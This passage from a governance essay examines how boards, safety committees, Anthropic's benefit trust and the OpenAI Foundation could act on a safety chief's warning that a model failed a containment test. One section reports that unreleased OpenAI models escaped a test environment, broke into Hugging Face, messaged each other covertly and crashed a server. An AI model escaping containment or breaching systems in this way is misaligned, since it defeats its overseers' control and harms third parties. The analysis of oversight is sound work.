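The *Boeing* case (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt mainly with financial risk, but no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. Managers told directors about safety when they chose to, and employees' safety complaints had no set route to the board. The lawsuit alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The Court of Chancery let claims proceed because the alleged facts suggested both that the board had set up no system for hearing about safety and that it had then ignored a crash that should have alarmed it.

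These decisions come close to requiring a reporting line from the safety staff to the board. An AI company that publishes warnings about models escaping human control would struggle to argue that containing them matters less to its business than preventing listeria matters to an ice cream maker's.

Yet directors rarely lose these suits. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness, and must set out detailed facts before they can question witnesses. The rulings in *Marchand* and *Boeing* established only that the suits could proceed. *Marchand* then settled for $60 million and *Boeing* for $237.5 million, and insurers covered the Boeing directors. Courts are also more receptive to these suits when a company has broken a law than when it has taken a bad business risk. California may have narrowed that gap for AI with SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026),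 a coalition of advocacy groups monitoring OpenAI, points out that the law exposes a developer to penalties for breaching its own published safety framework. If the chief executive's decision to ignore the failed test also breached the framework, the directors would have a legal violation to worry about.

Even so, the duty mostly requires directors to receive warnings and attend to them. A board that read the safety chief's report, questioned both sides for an hour and then allowed the release would probably have met it.

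### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors. They dismissed him on 17 November, but he returned to the job five days later.

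The warning had come from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors. He had weighed his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When he raised them, other directors asked him for a written report. The report accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing the technology safely, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

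Other directors already doubted what they were hearing from management. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Helen Toner testified she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Tasha McCauley said in a deposition that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors formally controlled the company, but their information about it came largely from the CEO they were supposed to supervise.

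Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted 4–0 to remove Altman. The board announced only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reconstructs what followed. By 18 November the press was reporting that investors and employees had pushed the board into seeking Altman's return. On the 19th the directors instead appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. On the 20th Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new laboratory there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The first name on their letter was that of Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, who had known about the dismissal in advance.

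Microsoft had promised jobs to every employee who signed, so their threat to leave was credible. It had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Many employees held equity, and a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could decide who ran OpenAI, but little of the company would remain if the staff left for Microsoft. Sutskever, who called his reversal "a Hail Mary", told the court that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company.

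Altman returned under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The other three directors who had voted against him lost their seats, and he regained his own in March 2024.

On one account, the board was right to act but had no one to support it. Toner and McCauley stand by the dismissal. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), they concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They have an obvious interest in blaming the structure, but the timetable supports them, because the board had the legal authority to act and still lost before it could have defended its decision in court.

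Others think the directors were to blame. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that their handling of the dismissal was "amateur city" and that he couldn't get clear answers about their reasons, Courthouse News reported. He was protecting a very large investment, but people with less at stake agreed. In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the philosophers Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas complained that four people had made such an important decision and explained it only in the vaguest terms. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It found that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal.

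Both accounts are probably right. Employees with shares to sell and jobs waiting at Microsoft had strong reasons to back Altman whatever the board told them. But the board gave them no reason to do otherwise, because it kept its evidence to itself. Some staff cared a great deal about safety, and they had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation. Congress handled the 2019 intelligence complaint better in this respect, since everyone could read the complaint before the impeachment vote.

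The crisis is also an imperfect guide to what would happen if directors acted on a failed containment test. The directors made the biggest demand they could, the chief executive's removal. A request to hold a model back for a month would threaten much less of what employees and investors value, and staff could examine the specific test result behind it.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

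OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than ten days after the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling very powerful AI (Fortune, 2024). The committee was a weak check at first. Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that managers would brief the committee on their evaluations of major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release.

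The safety committee's members were all OpenAI directors, so heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent they could be. OpenAI partly addressed this when it restructured in October 2025. To satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it placed the committee under the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and agreed that the chair would not be a director of the company under the foundation. The committee can require safeguards up to and including halting a release. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

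Soon afterwards, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases", but wouldn't say whether it had ever done so (Fortune, 2025). He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence so far that a board committee can slow down a leading AI company. Nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed, or for how long, and management may have agreed easily because the delays did the company little harm. The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A committee can ask for more data when it is merely unsure that the chief executive is right, which is much easier for a part-time director than deciding that he is wrong.

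The committee would have even more power if releases needed its approval, because a model would then have to wait for its decision instead of going out whenever the committee failed to object. The attorneys general's agreements describe a contractual right to approve the company's safety actions, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions it covers.

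The committee had four members in late 2025, including Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency. D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was still a member in August 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only he remained on the board. Paul Christiano joined in September. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and had advised the US government on testing advanced models.

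Christiano is unlikely to need persuading that a failed containment test matters. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He described these figures as rough personal beliefs. He also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk enough. Few companies appoint someone with such views to the body that reviews their products.

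The committee's first serious test came before he arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it had not yet released had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. There had been earlier signs. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, the company's responders connected suspicious activity with an evaluation but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

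OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody had, its authority over releases didn't help, because the break-in happened during testing. A safety committee that hears about a model only when management wants to launch it will miss dangers that arise earlier.

### Safety committees at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta

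According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's account of the company's share filing doesn't explain what the committee is responsible for or whether it can stop a release. Narasimhan's job may be good preparation, since a drug company's chief executive knows what it is like to hold back a product because of a bad trial result. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would need independent experts to tell them whether a containment test was realistic.

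A benefit trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Because the trust has this control, Nasdaq does not require the company's nominating committee to be fully independent. Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is also the chief executive's sister, on that committee. A director may hesitate to challenge management if he expects it to influence his reappointment.

As of 2025, neither Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, nor Meta had a board committee devoted to AI safety. Google DeepMind's safety framework sent warnings about dangerous capabilities to internal councils, which resemble OpenAI's safety advisory group more than an independent board committee.

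Meta does have a precedent in privacy. Its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent privacy committee on its board. The committee must approve the company's privacy compliance officers before they take up their posts, and only the committee can remove them. Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss them, even though he controls most of Meta's votes. A company of that size can evidently operate with a watchdog its chief executive can't fire, although Meta agreed to the arrangement only under pressure from a regulator.

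Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. That would help at companies that have none, but a committee can satisfy such a law and still learn very little.

### Who informs the directors

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) traced the path of a warning through OpenAI's procedures as they stood in October 2024. The Preparedness team reported its assessments to the safety advisory group, which decided whether to pass a case on to the company's leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could overrule them.

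The weak point was the advisory group, which sat between the Preparedness team and the board. The chief executive appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and membership rotated every year. Nothing protected members of the group or the Preparedness team from removal. If the team thought a model was dangerous and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. To use their veto, the directors had to hear about a problem from people whose posts depended on the chief executive.

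The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the same basic sequence. The advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. Directors can see a recommendation that the leaders rejected, but they may never learn of one that the advisory group decided not to make.

Caputo models his remedies on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whose income doesn't depend on Congress's annual budget. He proposes protecting the safety staff from removal, requiring the board to ratify their appointments rather than just be consulted, and setting aside money for their work regardless of the company's growth. He accepts that this would slow decisions and take resources from products, and he thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

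These ideas have precedents. A committee must approve Meta's privacy officers, who are also protected from removal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company to pay for whatever advisers its audit committee thinks it needs. A safety committee with the same right could hire its own engineers. Not For Private Gain can find no public evidence that OpenAI's committee has any dedicated staff, although the company agreed to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs.

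A clearer status for the safety staff would also prevent some arguments. Press reports said OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If directors had to ratify appointments to the team, they would know whether it existed.

A harder objection to Caputo's plan is that job protection may not hold. The President removed inspectors general in January 2025 despite their legal protection. A company's promise is weaker than a statute because a later board can change it, and a court is more likely to award a dismissed employee money than to give her job back. The Supreme Court's recent scepticism about protecting officials from removal by the President doesn't apply to private companies, so they can still offer this protection. But it would last only as long as the directors were willing to enforce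 it, and OpenAI's directors couldn't protect their own positions in November 2023.

### Taking the failed test to the board

Sometimes the safety chief won't need the board. OpenAI delayed a new model in September 2026 over security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety* (2026). In the hypothetical case, however, the chief executive has read the safety chief's report and kept the release date.

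If she can send the same report to the chair of a safety committee, the chair could call a meeting within two days, ask the chief executive for his reasons in writing and bring in a specialist to examine the test. If the model's release requires the committee's approval, the committee can delay it until it has an answer. No other candidate for Congress's role could act so quickly with powers it already has. The committee could also enforce the delay in most cases, because a chief executive is unlikely to risk his job, or expect his staff to risk theirs, to avoid waiting a few weeks.

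Her chances depend more on the directors' reasons to act. Outside directors of large companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, so a successful launch makes them richer. They also want to keep their seats, and seeing Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lose theirs may have made their successors careful. Concern for their reputations gives directors some reason to act, because they would share the blame if the model escaped, but like senators they would get little credit for preventing it.

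Some directors also have business interests to consider. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who want tighter oversight of the company, states that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the company's board. It also reports that D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is one of OpenAI's business partners. None of this proves that any of them would ignore a warning, but a member of Congress with similar ties to an agency's contractors would face awkward questions about overseeing that agency.

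Boards vary widely in competence. Kolter and Christiano could read the test logs themselves. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the directors who arrived after the 2023 crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported. Even an expert director has limited time, and a committee without its own staff must either do the analysis itself or ask management for it.

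The reporting line can greatly change the chance of a response, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a well-chosen committee has a 0.8 chance of understanding the watchdog's report and a 0.5 chance of then acting on it. If the report must pass through people the chief executive appoints and has only a 0.2 chance of arriving, the chance of a response is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. That is slightly worse than the 0.09 in the earlier example of an outside body that was much less likely to understand or act. If a direct line raises the chance of arrival to 0.9, the chance of a response rises to 0.36.

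A better reporting channel could matter more than anything else for an expert safety committee, though not for Congress, and it is easy to set up. The board could tell the safety chief today that she must report to it any test failure that management overrules, and that only the board can dismiss her.

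## Benefit trusts and controlling foundations

A director who owes his seat to the chief executive, or to investors who want a launch, has a reason to side with them. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to weaken that reason by letting a body with a public purpose choose directors. Anthropic uses a benefit trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, while OpenAI uses a nonprofit foundation that does have a stake. Either body could serve as a second principal for the safety chief when the chief executive has dismissed her warning about a failed containment test. But both act mainly through directors, so they would usually have to take her warning to the board before anything was done about it.

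### One share and four directors

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell its shares, sets out who gets which votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how these voting rights fit together.

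| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
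| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Shareholders decide most matters by general vote, including the election of three of the seven directors. The founders' share is a majority on its own, so they can choose all three if most of them agree. Otherwise, their share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The trust takes no part in the general vote, but since February it has had the right to choose the other four directors.

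On paper, the trust's directors can outvote everyone who profits from a release. Neither the founders nor the largest outside investors can elect a majority of the board. However, Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement, so the trustees can fill only three on their own.

The founders' share lapses if the number of the seven founders in Founder LLC stays below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders' departure wouldn't give the trustees more board seats, but it would break up the bloc behind the other three. The company has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission gaining control of the trust's share. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose in that case.

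### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when the company listed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

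Anthropic's filing describes the trustees' intended expertise as "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four cover most of that list well, and Stubbs has spent his career judging whether measurements support a surprising conclusion, which is much of what a dispute over a failed containment test requires. But none of them became known for work in AI safety. Paul Christiano, who did, was one of the trust's first five trustees. He left in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

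Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Management can comment on a candidate but has no vote. But the founders helped select the original trustees. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

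The founders' early influence should fade, since Shah is the only original trustee left. The short terms are more worrying because, if the trustees also vote on renewals, a majority could drop a difficult colleague within a year without giving the public a reason. The Federal Reserve's long terms protect its governors from this.

In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee without shares can still hope for a well-paid job at the company, much as an acting inspector general can hope for the permanent post, and so has a reason to avoid quarrels with management. Barring trustees from company jobs for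 a couple of years after they leave would be a simple remedy.

### Counting the votes

A four-to-three majority is lost if one of the four is absent or disagrees. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), describes the board as of early October, before the listing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela held two seats, and Yasmin Razavi held a third on behalf of investors. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. If the board tied, the chief executive had the casting vote, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

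Suppose the safety chief's company had the same board, and the trust's directors proposed delaying the release while the other three backed the chief executive:

| Trust directors in post | Number who want a delay | Votes for and against delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4–3 | The board delays the release |
| 4 | 3 | 3–4 | The release goes ahead |
| 3 | 3 | 3–3 | The release goes ahead |
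| 3 | 2 | 2–4 | The release goes ahead |

Without the investors' director's support, the delay passes only if the trust has filled all its seats and all four directors vote for it. If each of the four had an independent 0.8 chance of favouring a delay, the chance that all of them would is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Real directors influence one another, so their votes wouldn't be independent. The investors' director might also support the delay, in which case three of the four would be enough. Even so, a board could easily reject a delay that most of its members are each likely to support.

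A tied motion to delay the release fails, so the chief executive doesn't need his casting vote to defeat it. If the rules instead required the board to approve each release, three directors could block the model by refusing to approve it, unless he used a casting vote to approve his own plan. A disagreement with his safety chief probably wouldn't count as a conflict of interest, even though he has a large stake in the outcome.

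The four-to-three division survived the listing. The vacancy and the casting vote may not have, because Anthropic adopted a new charter to go public, as loops had predicted. If the fourth seat is now full, the trust's directors have a working majority, but they could lose it again through a resignation or a refusal to approve the trust's candidate for the seat that needs further consent. When loops wrote, the trustees had left Kreps's seat open for more than four months, a long time to go without the majority that gives the trust its importance.

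The trustees can also remove the directors they elect. If one of the four sided with the chief executive, the trustees could replace that director and the board could vote again. This would be drastic for a single vote and hard to complete in three weeks, but the possibility gives directors a reason to take the trustees' concerns seriously. A united majority could also dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not use their share to remove the trust's directors in retaliation, so those directors have firmer legal protection than most directors of a listed company.

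But the board may never vote on the release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that the board decides whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model. If management makes that decision by default, a director would need to know enough about the release to put it on the board's agenda.

### Who can overrule the trust

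From the start, sufficiently large majorities of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company said so in 2023 but didn't say how large the majorities had to be. A later post on AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI developers, quoted some of the details from the company's charter. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, stockholders had two ways to make such changes. One required 85 per cent of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. The other required a set proportion of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from an early funding round, and 75 per cent of the other preferred stock that carried votes.

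The 85 per cent figure has been widely repeated, but the second route was probably more practical because it required only the founders and the main investors to agree.

Anthropic amended that charter in September 2026. The following month, loops examined the new version and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of other classes. Loops concluded that any means of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

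The listing added employees as another group of voters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would receive a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues, and the October filing included it as Class E. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from that filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

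This is the best available account of the present rule, which replaces the 85 per cent threshold. Mowshowitz read a draft that Anthropic amended before the listing, so his account is better evidence of who holds the power than of the exact majorities they need. Outside shareholders no longer share that power, and the trust must now keep the support of the company's own staff instead.

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive against the board. Many of them had shares to sell, as many of Anthropic's employees now do. Class E stock pays its holders nothing, but a vote to overrule the trust could raise the value of the other shares they own. If staff at the safety chief's company behaved as OpenAI's did, the founders could easily get around the trust.

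They might not behave that way, however. Employees at an AI company can understand a containment test better than almost any investor, and some of them took the job because they worry about such failures. Requiring their consent also prevents the chief executive from overruling the trust alone. The outcome may depend on what the trust's directors tell the staff. OpenAI's directors gave employees one vague sentence. Directors who shared the test result with staff, along with the safety chief's reasons for believing it, would have a much better chance of persuading them.

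The trust's directors could also delay one release before anyone could overrule them, because organising a vote among thousands of employees would probably take longer than a board meeting.

### Designers and doubters

The trust's designers were trying to fix a weakness in the public benefit corporation. The law allows the directors of such a company to put the public ahead of profit, but shareholders normally elect them, so investors may replace directors who take the public purpose too seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented the trust as the remedy, because some directors would answer to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) made a similar case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describing an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". All three are lawyers who worked on the trust as Anthropic's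 outside counsel, and two are from the firm that advised Anthropic on its listing, so their account is informed but not neutral.

They could also defend the power to overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, and voters can't replace them the way they can replace a bad Congress. If the trustees became incompetent or used the board to pursue a private cause, the company would be stuck with them unless someone could change the trust. Anthropic has called the trust an experiment, and it is reasonable to want a way to end it if it fails.

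But the same power could end a trust that succeeds. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which AI Lab Watch published in 2024, argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. At the time, the trust elected a minority of the board, and the public didn't know how large a majority of stockholders could overrule it.

Part of that criticism no longer applies, because the trust now elects most of the directors and investors can't overrule it without the founders. But the post also warned that a company's real power structure may differ from the one in its documents, as OpenAI's did. The trust exists to act against people with very large sums at stake, and there is no well-known case of its doing so. Anthropic's trustees may have won arguments in private. OpenAI's safety committee had delayed releases for some time before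 its chair said so in court. Still, outsiders have little public evidence of how strong the trust is.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, raised a broader objection after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, arguing that even inventive corporate structures would struggle to tame the profit motive. He returned to the subject when Frazier (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast about the October filing. Anthropic's structure answers one version of his objection, since ordinary investors can't vote the trust's directors out. But competition and the need to pay bills can put commercial pressure on a company even without a shareholder vote.

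According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the year from October 2026. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent, both without a general vote, but they also supply it with computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent, but that this doesn't show they have used those rights to apply pressure.

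Anthropic, however, expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, enough to afford holding a model back for a month. The trustees would find it harder to insist on a year's delay, or to stop a whole line of research that competitors were pursuing, because the company's financial commitments would then begin to matter.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he thinks it still looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his view. They had an empty seat when the company listed, and could address the problem quite easily by giving it to someone who has run containment tests.

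### What reaches the trustees

None of this helps the safety chief if the trustees never hear from her. The charter that loops examined required the company to notify the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. This notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors. But a failed containment test is not a transfer, and selling access to a model that stays on the company's own computers probably isn't one either.

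The trust may have further rights that the public doesn't know about. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. A safety chief who doesn't know which decisions the trustees can block can't tell whether writing to them is worth the risk.

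Anthropic's safety policy has at times given the trustees more information. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy were to share a decision to go ahead with certain releases with the board and the trust before acting on it, along with the evidence and any internal feedback. This resembles the seven-day letter because the people who made the decision had to pass on material that might discredit it. An objection like the safety chief's should have been part of that material.

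However, the company wrote this rule for itself and has since rewritten the policy. The rule also left management to judge which feedback was relevant. No public rule clearly entitles an Anthropic safety officer to go to the trustees herself, or protects her from dismissal if she does.

It is also unclear whether the trustees have technical staff. They have other jobs or commitments, and they would need help to decide between a safety chief who says a model escaped and a chief executive who says the test was unrealistic. Stubbs might ask the right questions, but he would still need someone to answer them. If that person works for the chief executive, the trustees may defer to the chief executive, like the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

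Two engineers and a direct line to the safety team would probably help the trust more than another board seat. Neither would require changing the charter. The trustees could ask for both, and if management refused, their directors could use their majority to insist.

The trustees can speak to the public through Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary from the trust. The company intends to publish such a report every year. A trustee with a serious complaint could raise it in the commentary, much as an inspector general uses a six-monthly report to tell Congress about interference. But the company publishes the report, and a model due out in three weeks would be released before the next edition.

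### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company than Anthropic's trust does. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. The Foundation can therefore replace the whole board, so it doesn't have to hold together a narrow majority on a divided one.

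Most of the people who would have to use that power would be using it against themselves. All but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions, Kolter and Christiano, would need support from at least four of the others to make a majority. If the company's board had just approved the release over the safety chief's objection, those four would have to condemn a decision they had taken, or at least been present for, as company directors.

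The overlap helps the Foundation get information, because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing. Anthropic's trustees may have to find out second-hand. But the overlap also makes it harder for the Foundation to act on what it learns.

The Foundation also has a financial incentive to lean the same way. It owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake the company valued at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and its charitable plans depend heavily on that stake. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the final terms are better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But with so many shared directors, she told Stokel-Walker, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's trustees have less of a financial incentive because their share pays nothing.

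The Foundation's safety committee partly makes up for this. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. In the safety chief's case, if the chief executive replied that the failed test didn't breach any threshold, the committee could accept his point and still stop the release. Anthropic's trustees have no publicly known power comparable to this, and would have to persuade four directors to act for them.

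### What the attorneys general can enforce

OpenAI accepted these terms because it needed two state attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. A nonprofit's assets must serve its charitable purpose, and in the United States state attorneys general enforce that duty for the public because the people a charity is meant to benefit are usually too scattered to enforce it themselves. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so the attorneys general of both states examined the restructuring before it went ahead.

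California set out its terms in a signed memorandum of understanding, which put the powers of the Foundation and its safety committee in writing. Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions for not objecting, and gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who didn't also sit on the company's board. Kolter was already one, and Christiano joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear its discussions without being responsible for its decisions.

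If OpenAI broke these terms, either attorney general could investigate and go to court. This gives the Foundation an outside enforcer with no stake in the company, something Anthropic's trust appears to lack. Under the trust agreement as it stood in 2023, the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of shareholders could enforce the trust, even though the trust is meant to check their interests. They might sue trustees for neglecting the company's profits but would have little reason to sue them for neglecting safety.

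The attorneys general have some of Congress's strengths as a second principal. They are elected in both states, and they can demand documents and criticize a company publicly. They also share Congress's tendency to favor work that gets public attention. Restructuring one of the world's most valuable companies brought them national attention in 2025, but checking a year later that a committee has enough staff would bring them very little. Their successors may care less about terms they didn't negotiate.

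Their bargaining position has changed as well. Before the restructuring, OpenAI needed their cooperation, so they could ask for almost anything within reason. Now they have to show that OpenAI has broken a promise, and many of the promises are hard to check from outside. Aprill said it was hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

The safety chief's report also wouldn't normally reach either attorney general. The terms protect the committee's right to decide, and the committee exercises that right even if it reads her report and allows the release. The attorneys general would have a clear case if management hid the report from the committee or ignored an order to halt. They could therefore help protect the reporting line, but they are unlikely to read the reports themselves.

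### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a similar but longer-running experiment on a less dangerous subject. It began taking cases in October 2020. Its members, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians, decide whether Facebook and Instagram were right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other members. The company put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the Board's work, and in 2022 promised another $150 million.

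Although Meta created the Oversight Board, the Board has overturned the company's original decision in most of the cases it has decided. A trust pays the Board's members, and the trustees can't remove them for how they vote. The Board also has its own staff to do research. This is encouraging for Anthropic's trust, because it suggests that people can disagree with the company that created their jobs if it can't easily remove them.

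But Meta limited in advance what the Oversight Board could make it do. The company must obey a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It only has to consider the Board's wider recommendations and respond to them. In 2023 the Board ruled against Meta over a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took the video down but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

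Meta also kept control of the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its policy on hateful speech. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not said publicly whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. An AI company could similarly respect a benefit trust's decision about one model and then rewrite the safety policy for the next.

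The Board has had trouble getting information, too. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and asked whether his account had received special treatment. The company disclosed a system called cross-check, which gave some prominent users' posts extra review, and later said that it affected only a small number of decisions. That September the Wall Street Journal reported that the system had covered millions of accounts. The Board said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Although the Board had independent members, secure funding and a staff, it learned how large the system was from a newspaper, because an employee, Frances Haugen, had copied internal documents and taken them out of the company.

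## Shareholders

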